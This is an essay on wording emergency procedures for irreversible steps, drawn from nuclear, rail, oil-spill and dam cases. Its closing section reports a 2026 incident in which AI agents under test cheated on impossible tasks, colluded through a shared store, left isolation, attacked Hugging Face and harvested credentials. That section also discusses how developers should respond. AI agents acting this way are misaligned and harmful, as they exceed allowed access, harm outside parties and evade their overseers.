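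Repeat-back would probably not have prevented the mistake, because everyone passed on the number correctly. They needed a form with blanks for where, at what height and when a reading was taken, who took it, and whether it was measured or calculated. An official who saw that the place was blank would have had an obvious reason to ask where the reading was taken. Another blank, for whether the plant was releasing the gas deliberately and could stop, might have brought out the other missing facts.

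A form would not have solved every problem. The telephone lines were overloaded, and people about 100 miles away were judging a plant they could not see. Some of them had a mistaken report that a form alone would not have corrected. The governor's right to decide was the safeguard that worked. Because the NRC could only recommend an evacuation, he had a reason to check the advice, and Gerusky had time to object. The present rules also shorten the chain of communication by having the plant send its recommendation directly to state and local authorities.

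The governor's check did not prevent all the harm. Residents heard about an evacuation, were told to stay indoors, and then learned that some of them should leave after all. More than 100,000 people left over the following days, although many were reacting to later fears about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. A procedure should therefore keep a recommendation off the radio until someone has decided on it, unless waiting would leave people in immediate danger.

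### Thirteen minutes at East Palestine

Keith Drabick, the fire chief and incident commander at East Palestine, never got the advice that might have changed his mind about burning the contents of the five tank cars. He had no vinyl chloride specialist on his staff. Norfolk Southern and its hazardous-materials contractors recommended the burn on 6 February 2023, and Drabick later testified that he had been given 13 minutes to decide.

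The contractors had some grounds for concern. Fire had heated the cars, their pressure relief devices had been releasing gas, and safety literature on vinyl chloride lists polymerisation among the dangers of heating it. They couldn't look inside a car to see whether the reaction had begun, but they could measure the temperature on the outside, where a runaway reaction should have shown up as a continuing rise.

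OxyVinyls, which made the chemical, had been in touch with the railway's contractors. But Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told senators in 2024 that OxyVinyls' experts were not in the room when Drabick was deciding. He therefore heard only one recommendation and didn't know that OxyVinyls disagreed with the reason for it.

The NTSB found that the burn was unnecessary and that the failure to pass on this disagreement helped make the release more severe. Norfolk Southern maintains that the burn was "the only option to protect the community", according to Inside Climate News' *NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff*. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials who took part knew the fire might release cancer-causing dioxins but preferred that to an explosion.

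That comparison depends on how likely an explosion was. On that question, the NTSB's temperature evidence is more convincing than the claims of a company defending its own advice.

Drabick needed a second source of advice that did not pass through the railway. American rules require the shipping papers for hazardous cargo to carry an emergency telephone number, so a commander can often reach someone who knows the chemical. But he may not know what the cargo is. The NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) includes a section on whether people can read placards, the signs that identify a tank car's contents. The railway therefore has to send firefighters its list of the train's cargo as a notification, well before anyone consults them or their chief about a burn.

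A procedure for breaching a tank car might read: "Before anyone breaches the car, the incident commander must speak directly to the maker's technical expert and ask whether the reaction is happening, which reading would show it, and what could change in the next hour. Anyone who sets a deadline for the decision must explain what will happen when it passes. If the maker does not answer within 15 minutes and the temperature is rising, decide without the maker. If the temperature is steady or falling, keep people away, keep measuring and keep calling."

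This wording requires the conversation but leaves the decision with the commander. It also stops a contractor from summarising the expert's view for him. If several experts disagree, he should hear from each of them directly, because a summary tends to leave out the objection he needs to hear. The instruction would not have forced Norfolk Southern to be candid, and a commander under pressure might have skipped it. But 13 minutes is long enough for a telephone call, and if the chief had asked what set the deadline, somebody would have had to justify it.

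### Consent before an oil spill

When an emergency would leave too little time to get outsiders' consent, they can sometimes give it beforehand. American authorities approve the use of oil dispersants this way. These chemicals break a floating slick into droplets that mix into the water, and they generally work best soon after a spill, before the oil thickens. Nobody can remove them from the sea afterwards. They also shift some of the harm from birds and beaches to fish, eggs and larvae under the surface.

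During a spill, the decision belongs to the federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer if the oil is at sea. Without a prior agreement, the coordinator normally needs approval from members of a regional response team, a standing group of federal agencies and states. A pre-authorisation plan gives that approval in advance for particular waters and conditions. In the version of the federal rule on Casemine, a legal database, the members who act on the plan are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the states with jurisdiction over the water, and the Commerce and Interior departments, which are responsible for natural resources. These members have different interests, and they do not include the company that spilled the oil.

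RRT-6's *FOSC Dispersant Pre-Approval Guidelines and Checklist* (2001) set out how dispersant pre-approval works off Texas and Louisiana. (RRT-6 is the regional response team there, and FOSC is the federal on-scene coordinator.) The team attached letters from the two federal wildlife agencies. The pre-approved area begins 3 nautical miles from shore or where the water is 10 metres deep, whichever is farther out, and extends to 200 nautical miles.

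Suppose a ship spills oil 30 nautical miles off Louisiana. The officer who takes the first call fills in a form with the location, the type and amount of oil, the weather, and how soon an aircraft could start spraying. The coordinator then goes through these questions:

- Is the dispersant likely to do the environment more good than harm?
- Could the oil soon reach waters outside the approved area? The coordinator draws a circle of 10 nautical miles around the spill and excludes any part that is too shallow or too close to land.
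- Was a spraying contractor already under contract before the spill?
- If aircraft will do the spraying, is the wind no more than 25 knots, with visibility of at least 3 nautical miles and no cloud below 1,000 feet?

Spraying is allowed only in daylight and only with a dispersant on the national list. When aircraft do the spraying, a controller in a separate plane directs it and keeps it at least 1,000 feet from birds and away from marine mammals and turtles. If the spill meets the conditions, the coordinator can approve the first flight without convening the regional response team.

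As soon as dispersant use seems likely, someone has to alert the federal wildlife survey specialists and send a monitoring team, which must at least watch the results from the air. The coordinator notifies the regional response team as soon as practicable after approving the spraying, keeps it informed, and sends results within 24 hours. If the first flights have worked, more can follow without further approval.

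RRT-6 also included a sensible rule for what to do while waiting for a reply. The coordinator should get a detailed weather report from a government scientist but must not delay the decision for it. Until the report arrives, the coordinator uses the weather conditions the spiller reported in the first call.

Even this careful checklist confuses asking with telling. When bad weather delays the spraying, the coordinator must "consult with RRT 6 members", which the next sentence explains as contacting them "to notify them". The confusion does little harm here because the aircraft are waiting anyway. In a procedure for good weather and moving oil, a coordinator who took "consult" literally could lose the afternoon waiting for opinions that nobody meant to request.

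If a spill falls outside the plan, the coordinator needs approval as usual. RRT-6 (2005) has separate guidelines for waters closer to shore, where the coordinator still needs the team's approval. RRT-6's *R6 Countermeasures Playbook* (2014) directs readers to the 2001 guidelines for the open sea and to an expedited process near the coast. It also requires a coordinator who uses certain countermeasures without prior consultation to consult the team and the natural-resource agencies as soon as possible afterwards.

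Other regions handle the balance differently. RRT III (1997), an agreement for the mid-Atlantic region, refers to a plan under which using dispersants requires the concurrence of the affected states, the Interior and Commerce departments, and the EPA. The coordinator may use them without that concurrence if human life is in danger. This exception has the same purpose as the emergency power to depart from a reactor's licence, but it removes the need for other parties' consent.

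### Harm that nobody foresaw

The people who sign a plan can't know where a shoal of fish will be on the day of a spill, or which bay a village will be fishing in. They have to agree to the plan based on an average case, even though a spill will harm a particular place. Some of the people affected may never have seen the plan, and their government may have signed it years before they moved to the area.

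Distance from shore addresses part of this objection, because more water dilutes the oil and dispersant before they reach a beach. Planners can also exclude places they already know to be vulnerable, even small ones. A table of zones published by the National Academies includes Raritan Bay, near New York, in one zone but leaves out Spermaceti Cove. Other conditions address what planners can't know in advance. A controller over the Gulf can see turtles that nobody could have mapped in 2001 and direct the aircraft away from them.

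Alaska left more of the decision until the day of the spill. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation says pre-authorisation is "not the same as" pre-approval, because it only speeds up the review of a request to use dispersant. The pre-authorised area begins 24 miles offshore. Public meetings over the winter of 2013 to 2014 brought in nearly 700 comments on the draft, and after the guidelines took effect in January 2016, federal coordinators spent two years asking the public which places to avoid. While the plan was still a proposal, the trade newspaper Petroleum News reported that the state and the EPA would have to review each decision, and that responders would have to test the dispersant before using it on a large scale.

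Reviewing each request takes account of local conditions that a map would miss, but it brings outside bodies back into a decision that may have to be made within a few hours of daylight. The Gulf guidelines favour speed and rely on observers to catch local problems. Alaska's approach makes more sense where officials know less about the wildlife or where people depend heavily on fishing. Under either approach, a village needs to see the map before a spill. Hundreds of comments are evidence that people had a chance to object, but not that those most at risk agreed.

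The Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 exposed a problem that none of these geographical limits solves. According to EPA (2021), responders spread about a million gallons of dispersant on the surface of the Gulf over three months and injected about three quarters of a million gallons into the oil at the broken well, a mile down, which nobody had done before. The 2001 guidelines let spraying continue without new approval as long as the results were good. That works well for a spill that lasts a few days, but over three months each flight could meet every condition while the total far exceeded what the signatories had probably imagined.

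The EPA responded with new monitoring requirements for such unusual uses. In a wider revision of the rules, it also changed how authorities develop, approve and review pre-authorisation plans. Better monitoring will help officials notice harm sooner, but they also need a point at which they must ask again.

An agreement can limit how long the consent lasts, how much dispersant it covers and which methods responders may use. For example, the consent could lapse after five days of spraying or when responders want to inject dispersant underwater, whichever comes first. The coordinator would ask for a renewal on the third day. If no answer came by the end of the fifth day, spraying would stop, because nobody had agreed to more dispersant and crews could still skim or burn the oil. The exception for danger to human life would still apply.

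## How the text is worded and tested

A consent that lapses after five days of spraying becomes ambiguous if bad weather grounds the aircraft on the second day. The coordinator may count only the days when aircraft flew, while a state official counts every day from the first flight. Both readings are reasonable, and the writer could have prevented the argument by giving an expiry date and hour.

Nuclear engineers have worked on problems with emergency procedures since Three Mile Island. Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, reviewed texts from nine plants for the NRC. They found instructions placed inside cautions, equipment names that differed from the labels on the control panel, and procedures whose last page was not clearly marked as the last. Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981), in *Guidelines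 for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, drafted rules for writers. NUREG-0899, the NRC's 1982 guidelines, calls for each plant to have a writer's guide, a rulebook that keeps its procedures consistent. NRC staff thought it more important to check how a plant produced its procedures than to review the texts once, because a single review would not cover later revisions.

The US Department of Energy's (DOE) *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) set similar rules for DOE facilities. It covers operation and maintenance, and DOE planned a separate guide for emergencies. DOE had archived it by 2019, according to EFCOG's *HPI Crosswalk with DOE documents* (2019), but the approach is still in use. For example, a guide by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte gives writers a fixed set of action verbs and a list of common error traps.

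### Eight drafting rules

The valve numbers and values in these examples are invented.

| Rule | Bad line | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | Shut V-3, start the standby fan and open V-7. | 1. Shut V-3. 2. Start the standby fan. 3. Open V-7. |
| Condition before action | Open V-7 if containment pressure is above 400 kPa. | IF containment pressure is above 400 kPa, THEN open V-7. |
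| IF for a check now, WHEN for an event to wait for | IF pressure falls below 200 kPa, THEN shut V-7. | WHEN pressure falls below 200 kPa, THEN shut V-7. |
| No mixed AND and OR | IF pressure is above 400 kPa AND the sprays have failed OR radiation at V-7 is rising, THEN open V-7. | IF pressure is above 400 kPa, AND at least one of these is true: (a) the sprays have failed, (b) radiation at V-7 is rising, THEN open V-7. |
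| Numbers with units and a range | Keep pressure at about 300. | Keep containment pressure between 280 and 320 kPa absolute. |
| Fixed meanings for "shall", "should" and "may" | The town should be told about the release. | Telephone the town's duty officer. |
| Warning before the step | Open V-7. WARNING: This releases radioactive gas into the yard. | WARNING: Opening V-7 releases radioactive gas into the yard. 5. Open V-7. |
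| No action hidden in a warning | WARNING: Clear the yard before opening V-7. | WARNING: Opening V-7 releases radioactive gas into the yard. 4. Clear the yard. 5. Open V-7. |

Morgenstern and colleagues limited each step to one operation and 30 words, with a space beside it for a tick. If a step contains three actions, an interrupted operator can't tell from the tick marks which of them he has done. They also wanted writers to name the exact valve, because two operators told to "open one letdown valve" may each open a different one.

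The condition comes before the instruction because people act as they read. *Writing Procedures*, a style guide from the software company Chef, explains that users rarely read ahead, so they may carry out an instruction before reaching the words that exclude their case. If the step is irreversible, they can't undo it once they read the condition.

IF and WHEN are easy to confuse in ordinary English. An operator who reads "IF pressure falls below 200 kPa" may check the gauge, see 350, and never return to the step. If the step begins with WHEN, he knows he will have to come back to it. Boston Edison's *Writers' Guide for Emergency Operating Procedures*, written for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, also puts hold points in an octagon, the shape of a stop sign, and begins them with WAIT UNTIL. The guide's example lists four conditions, any of which lets the crew proceed, whereas TEPCO's staff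 had no such list for Okuma.

A step that mixes AND with OR can lead two careful operators to do opposite things. Suppose the pressure is 250 kilopascals and radiation at the valve is rising. One operator thinks the rising radiation is enough and opens the valve. The other thinks high pressure is always required and keeps it shut. Boston Edison told its writers to avoid mixing the two where possible, and otherwise to use a decision table or a series of yes/no questions.

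Numbers in a procedure have to suit the instrument as well as the calculation. Morgenstern and colleagues warned against asking for more precision than a display can show, four years before the Davis-Besse crew struggled with their level gauge. For pressure, the unit must also show whether the figure is absolute or measured above atmospheric pressure. Vague adverbs need to be replaced with figures. For example, "periodically check the radiation monitors" becomes "check the radiation monitors at least every 30 minutes", and the Deepwater Horizon crew would have needed a figure in place of "rapidly".

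In a guide or an emergency plan, "shall" imposes a duty, "should" recommends something, and "may" leaves a choice. In the steps, DOE replaced "shall", "will", "should" and "must" with plain commands such as "open". "The supervisor may vent at 400 kPa" authorizes the supervisor to vent without specifying when he must, and the same is true of "may" clauses in AI companies' policies. If the writer means a duty, the line needs a command. But a command can still leave the duty unclear, as "Coordinate with the town" does.

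A warning concerns danger to people, and a caution concerns damage to equipment. DOE put both immediately before the step they apply to, on the same page. Neither should contain an action, because warning and caution boxes have no step number and no place to tick off a completed action. If the instruction to clear the yard appeared only in a warning, a crew working down the numbered steps could miss it and open V-7 with people still there.

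### What inspectors found at 29 plants

Plants had these rules by 1982, but many didn't follow them. After the first four audits, NRC staff looked at more plants. At first they checked whether each company had followed its own programme for writing procedures. According to the NRC, they switched in early 1988 to checking whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable.

Inspection teams visited plants between March and October 1988. They compared the procedures with the technical guidelines they were based on, walked through steps in the control room and the plant, and watched crews use the procedures on simulators. At Crystal River, in Florida, a six-person team took two weeks. The NRC published the results in April 1989 as NUREG-1358. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide* (Ostrom, Hill and colleagues) puts the number of plants at 29, but the NRC's history of the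 programme gives 28.

Ostrom and colleagues, who were writing procedures for a government test reactor in Idaho, attribute most of the problems with plants' procedures to weak writer's guides, poor production of the text, inadequate verification and validation, and poor training. Some guides said little or nothing about how to format certain kinds of step. Some plants had written the guide only after the procedures, and operators had often had little say in it. Careless copying could leave pages unreadable or missing. A few plants had skipped verification and validation altogether.

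The inspections continued until September 1991. The NRC (1992) reported that some companies had improved but that its staff still found technical problems in most of the later inspections. These included misleading logic, wrong or missing steps, and poor guidance on critical actions such as overriding an interlock. Some steps relied on instruments the plant didn't have. Others required equipment that was out of reach or not in place, or actions that the accident would have made impossible.

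Clearer wording would have fixed the first group of faults but not the second. Even a clear instruction to open a valve by hand is useless if radiation fills the corridor, as it did at Fukushima Unit 1. The inspectors' lists also don't show how dangerous the faults were. At Crystal River, NRC inspectors found many deficiencies but still judged the procedures adequate for the plant to keep running. The NRC added no requirements after either round of inspections, but it warned that poor procedures could directly impair a crew's response and noted that they had already contributed to failures in operators' periodic requalification tests.

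### The Wivenhoe Dam manual

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia, is owned by the state-owned company Seqwater. It stores drinking water up to a lake level of 67 metres above sea level and keeps the space above that for floods. During a flood, engineers must decide how fast to release water. Releasing it early may close rural bridges and flood low ground unnecessarily if the rain stops. Holding it back uses up space they may need the next day, and if the lake fills, they may have to release far more at once. They can't take back water they have released, and if they wait too long, they can no longer release it gradually.

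In January 2011 the engineers were using a manual from 2009 that set out four strategies.

| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Upper limit, in cubic metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Limit disruption to rural life downstream | 1,900 |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Change over from rural to urban protection | 3,500 |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas from flooding | 4,000 |
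| W4 | Above 74 m | Protect the dam itself | None |

The word "predicted" in the table caused a dispute worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineers had to make predictions using the best forecast rainfall and stream-flow information available. They ran their models both with and without forecast rain, but chose releases mainly on the basis of rain that had already fallen, because they didn't trust the forecasts enough to flood people because of them. Their critics argued that a prediction had to include forecast rain. An engineer could defend either approach as using the "best" information.

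Two other parts of the manual left room for disagreement. W2 and W3 covered the same range of lake levels, and once the lake reached 68.5 metres the engineers were to switch to either one "as appropriate". Each strategy had a "primary consideration", but the engineers still had to weigh lower-ranked aims, so someone using W3, which put Brisbane first, could hold back water to keep a rural bridge open. A release of 1,500 cubic metres per second was within the limits of W1, W2 and W3, so nobody could tell from the gates alone which strategy was in use.

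The lake passed 68.5 metres on the morning of 8 January. Very heavy rain followed, and on the evening of 11 January the dam was releasing about 7,500 cubic metres per second. Brisbane flooded, and the river peaked there on 13 January.

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry reported in March 2012 that the engineers had breached the manual by staying with W1 from 8 am on 8 January until the evening of 9 January, when they should have been using W3. It also doubted their later account of which strategies they had chosen and referred three of them to the state's misconduct watchdog, which cleared them. The breach did not mean that the engineers had made the flood worse, which is much harder to prove. A hydrologist who advised the inquiry thought they had come close to the best result possible under the manual.

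Thousands of flood victims then sued in New South Wales. In November 2019 the trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, found that the engineers had been negligent. He read the manual as requiring them to take forecast rain into account, and found that they should have released more water earlier. He held Seqwater, SunWater (another state-owned company) and the state of Queensland liable. SunWater and the state settled for 440 million Australian dollars. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding against it. Queensland law required the court to judge the engineers' conduct by the standards of competent professional practice. The court held, without endorsing the manual's wording, that the claimants had not proved negligence by that test.

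It would be unfair to blame the flood on the manual's wording, because the rain was exceptional, forecasts for a single catchment are unreliable, and the lake had limited capacity. Some of the engineers had also helped write the manual, so they could hardly claim not to know it. But ten years of hearings about what four people did on one weekend suggest that the text failed to meet a basic requirement, which is that a reader should be able to tell which instruction applies at a given moment and show afterwards which one the crew followed.

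Better wording might have been:

1. Every three hours, calculate the peak lake level from rain that has fallen.
2. Repeat the calculation with the weather bureau's 24-hour forecast added.
3. IF the higher result is 68.5 metres or more, THEN stop using Strategy W1.
4. Record the time, both results and the strategy now in use.

Step 3 settles whether to act on forecast rain, which the engineers had to decide for themselves in 2011. Following it would sometimes mean cutting off a village because of rain that never arrived. A different writer might wait for the rain to fall and accept a greater risk to Brisbane. That choice determines who suffers when the forecast is wrong, so officials should make it with the villages and the city before the wet season.

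The manual did handle departures well. The senior engineer could depart from its procedures to meet its aims, after a reasonable attempt to consult named senior people. If he couldn't reach them in a reasonable time, he could go ahead.

### Verification, validation and joint exercises

Verification checks that a text is technically correct and follows the writer's guide. Someone other than the writer compares each value with the engineering analysis, each name with the label on the panel, and each tool with what is in the cupboard. Validation checks that people can use the text. Ostrom and colleagues describe three ways to validate a text: a discussion around a table, a walk-through on the real equipment, and a run on a simulator.

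Each month the shifts at the Idaho reactor discussed the draft procedures, and the writers revised them. The operators asked for IF and THEN on separate lines, which turned out to be easier to follow. The writers found the general examples in their guide of little use because they struggled to adapt examples that didn't come from their own plant.

Validation of an irreversible step has to include timing the crew. The test starts when the instruments first show the trigger, and an observer records how long the crew takes to notice, decide, call and act. The writer then uses the slowest credible times to calculate the latest safe start. A tabletop discussion could easily miss how long operators need in practice to get a pump running, as with the startup pump at Davis-Besse. The test should also include failures the accident is likely to cause, such as a dead display or a dark corridor.

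Since a crew can't test a venting procedure by actually venting, they can rehearse it by putting on the suits, carrying the flashlights to the valve, and stopping with a hand on the wheel. The times will be fairly realistic for every step before opening the valve.

Disputed wording needs a simpler test. The writer gives several people the same readings and asks each one separately which step applies and what they would do next. If the Wivenhoe engineers had done this with a lake at 68.4 metres and heavy rain in the forecast, they might well have given different answers, and could then have corrected the text before an emergency. Someone from outside the writing group should take part, since people who wrote a sentence together tend to remember what they meant by it.

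Outsiders also have to practise with the crew. American nuclear plants hold an exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and the rules require varied scenarios so that participants can't memorise their responses. Such an exercise tests whether the telephone number works, whether the official who answers has the power to agree, and whether "consult" means the same in the county's procedure as in the plant's, none of which the plant can verify by itself.

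An exercise is too easy if every official knows the date and waits by the telephone, because it then does not test the plant's no-reply rule. The organisers should make the mayor unreachable, have a deputy ask for a lawyer, or pass on a radiation reading without its location. They should also time the calls, because their length is the "time to coordinate" in the latest safe start. Even then, an exercise cannot reproduce the reluctance that held back the supervisor at Davis-Besse, because everyone taking part knows that no gas will escape and no farm will flood.

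### The evidence for these rules

There is little experimental support for this advice. Ostrom and colleagues searched the literature and found that most advice on writing procedures was "good practice" that nobody had proved by experiment.

Fuchs and colleagues report second-hand that a US Air Force researcher named Inaba cut aircraft maintenance errors almost to zero by using short sentences, controlled vocabulary and a standard format. This result may not carry over to emergencies, because a mechanic can read a line twice, while a crew watching the pressure rise may not have time. Fuchs and colleagues also acknowledge that the nuclear industry had not yet studied how particular errors relate to procedures.

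DOE cites an industry study that attributed to missing or inadequate warnings a quarter of all "human performance events", meaning incidents in which people's actions played a part. Such figures depend on investigators' judgement after the event and don't show how many of the people involved would have heeded a better warning.

In 1973 the psychologists Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid gave people the same complicated rules as ordinary prose, short sentences, a flowchart or a table. On the harder problems, people did worst with ordinary prose, which supports the advice on splitting up conditions. In a 1995 study for the NRC, Sharolyn Converse had eight teams of two licensed operators run a scaled-down reactor plant with either paper or computerised procedures. In the simulated accidents, the teams made about half as many errors with the computer but were slower to begin. The extra accuracy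 might not be worth the delay if the latest safe time to start is close. The sample was also very small, and the experiment compared paper with a screen, so it can't settle how to word either.

Neither experiment tested an irreversible step or a step that needed an outsider's answer. The case for the eight rules therefore rests mainly on the inspections, on accidents, and on the fact that some badly worded lines have two meanings that anyone can work out on paper. This is good evidence for removing the ambiguity, which takes little effort, but much weaker evidence for any claim about how many accidents that would prevent.

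### Following the wrong text to the letter

Precise wording makes a mistake in the text more dangerous, because a disciplined crew will follow it. On Piper Alpha, the emergency instructions clearly told workers to go to the accommodation block and wait for helicopters. Fire and smoke kept the helicopters away, and most of the men who stayed in the block died there. Many of the survivors had ignored the instructions and climbed down or jumped into the sea. Poor leadership made the instructions deadlier, since nobody in charge told the men to give up on the helicopters.

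Fuchs and colleagues wanted to turn each unexpected situation into a prescribed procedure as quickly as possible, so that operators would have to improvise less and less. They accepted that this would be slow and that operators would need their own knowledge in the meantime. Thirty years later, staff at Fukushima Daiichi still had to improvise for days. NRC inspectors also found wrong steps in procedures that companies had already approved. A writer should assume that the text contains errors that nobody has found yet.

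The men on Piper Alpha needed a condition for when to stop following the instruction to go to the accommodation block, such as "IF smoke enters the block, OR no helicopter has landed within 15 minutes, THEN leave by the nearest route to the sea." This is more precise than the original instruction and less likely to trap anyone. Vaguer wording, such as "go to the accommodation block as appropriate", would have been a poor remedy because it would have given the men no better idea that the helicopters weren't coming.

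Boston Edison's guide has a standard format for such conditions, the override statement. It applies throughout a group of steps, marked by a shaded line down the side of the page, so the crew can stop without waiting to reach a particular step. In one example, operators isolate the containment vent if the release of radioactivity outside the plant is expected to reach a set limit.

Overrides cover only failures that the writer has imagined. To help with other failures, each irreversible step should state its purpose in one line, such as "Purpose: keep the containment from bursting." An operator who knows this purpose and sees the pressure falling before he opens the valve has a reason to stop and ask. The supervisor can also use the purpose to justify departing from the step, but not waiting past the latest safe start.

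Crews also need a quick way to get a bad instruction changed. Ostrom and colleagues, citing the investigation, note that operators at Three Mile Island had no formal way to contribute to procedure updates. At Pilgrim, any change to the content meant reissuing the whole procedure, so that nobody would work from a mix of old and new pages. An organisation that shares a procedure with outsiders must also replace their copies. Otherwise the crew may start venting at the new pressure while the town still expects venting at the old one.

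## Irreversible actions in AI incidents, and what happened in 2026

A developer whose AI agents act outside their limits can respond in several ways, some of them irreversible. The table below lists the main responses, assuming nobody has made copies first. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system.

| Action | What the developer can restore | What may be lost for good | Outsiders affected |
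|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agents | The agents, if their memory is saved | Time, live connections | Owners of systems where the agents left something running |
| Cut network access | The connection, often within minutes | The chance to see what is happening outside | Everyone who shares the connection |
| Revoke credentials | Access, by issuing new credentials | Work that fails in the meantime | Anyone whose programs use the same credentials |
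| End a training run | The model as of its last checkpoint | The computation since then | Customers waiting for the model |
| Wipe an environment | The machines, from a clean copy | Memory, logs and files stored nowhere else | Victims and investigators who need the records |
| Delete weights | The model, if a backup survives | The model, and the chance to study why it misbehaved | Investigators, and customers who rely on the model |
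| Cut off customers | The service | Whatever customers could not do during the outage | Customers and the people they serve |
| Disclose publicly | Nothing, though the developer can correct mistakes | Secrecy | The affected party, and makers of software with unrepaired flaws |

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows a limit of pausing agents. These agents had left a program running on Hugging Face's machines, and a pause would have cut off its instructions without removing it.

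A developer can also revoke only its own credentials. The agents had found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet, and only Hugging Face could revoke those.

Deleting weights is the hardest action to undo, and it may achieve less than it appears to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August says that instead of deleting the weights, the company moved the saved versions of the model that had led the attack, and of related models, into restricted storage. It also removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. By 23 July staff had reported all work with this family of models shut down, but they later found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. If OpenAI had ordered deletion on 23 July, it might have destroyed the copies it could study and missed the one that was still running. Someone could steal or restart a model in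 restricted storage, but a model that isn't running does nothing, so a developer that can secure the copies has time to decide whether to delete them.

Because the agents were running in internal tests, OpenAI did not need to cut off customers, but it did have to decide what to disclose. When it found a flaw in another company's software in early July, it told the maker privately, which gave the maker a chance to repair the flaw before other attackers learned of it. Public disclosure can also help. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and the announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch.

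### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were looking for ways to cheat.

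The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's side of the events comes from METR and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 to 6 July | After an outage, OpenAI's responders find that the software store has an intruder with administrator powers. They take it offline, replace it and tell its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. |
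| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detects them, locks them out on the 13th and contacts Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a machine there. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. It has told law enforcement but does not know whose agents they were. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
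| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 points to new activity inside OpenAI's network. At 17:37 responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and calls Hugging Face. The two companies work out that they are investigating the same attack, and OpenAI blocks the test completely. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. |

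Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI made the connection only because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI was calling about. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's later written report gives the date as 17 July. Either way, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so the call did not count as notice.

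OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI's report largely agrees. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team had noticed some of them, but after the outage the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the messages mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests once it had closed the known route to administrator powers. That condition was sensible for an ordinary software fault, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to work around obstacles. They reached the internet again on 8 July.

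On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys. Some delay is normal while responders work out what an alert means, and staff at first had no reason to link this one to Hugging Face. But they could have paused the test while they investigated, since a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. OpenAI now says it is building a system that applies a no-reply rule to its own staff, ending a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

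It is also unclear what ended most of the attack. METR found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. It thinks something outside the agents shut them down but could not establish what. The remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later, so anyone watching only the number of messages would have concluded too early that the danger had passed.

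### Stopping quickly and keeping the evidence

Cybersecurity agencies have long warned victims of intrusions against cleaning up too fast. In 2020 the agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand listed common mistakes in a joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*. These include repairing machines before investigators have copied the memory and logs, and resetting passwords or blocking the intruder's addresses before anyone knows how much the intruder controls. An intruder who notices the resets or blocks may return by another route.

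This advice has limits because leaving an intruder in place to watch can let the intruder attack others, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* warned in 2012. AI agents make waiting more dangerous because they work fast. In July, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

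The developer owns the machines that its agents run on, so it can usually pause an agent and save its memory at the same time. A company facing a remote human intruder cannot do this. Pausing an agent quickly therefore puts little evidence at risk, while wiping it quickly puts a lot at risk.

It is unclear how much data survived OpenAI's first clean-up, on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised store's data. But it told METR that the switch to a new store erased all the messages on the old board, and Willison also wrote in his summary of the conference talk that OpenAI deleted them. Both accounts could be true if staff copied the old data before switching to an empty store. OpenAI's report quotes a message an agent wrote on 12 May, so some record of the earlier messages survived. However, METR saw only one agent's transcript from before the switch, and no board messages from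 the ten days before it.

The second clean-up went better. The agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders preserved those files before removing them, and found the Hugging Face credentials among them. If they had just emptied the account, they might not have known to call Hugging Face. For outside parties, the best reason to copy files before deleting them is that the files may show who else needs to be warned.

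Responders also need to move the evidence out of the agents' reach. On 19 July agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator powers. The safest course is to make an offline copy and then remove the original.

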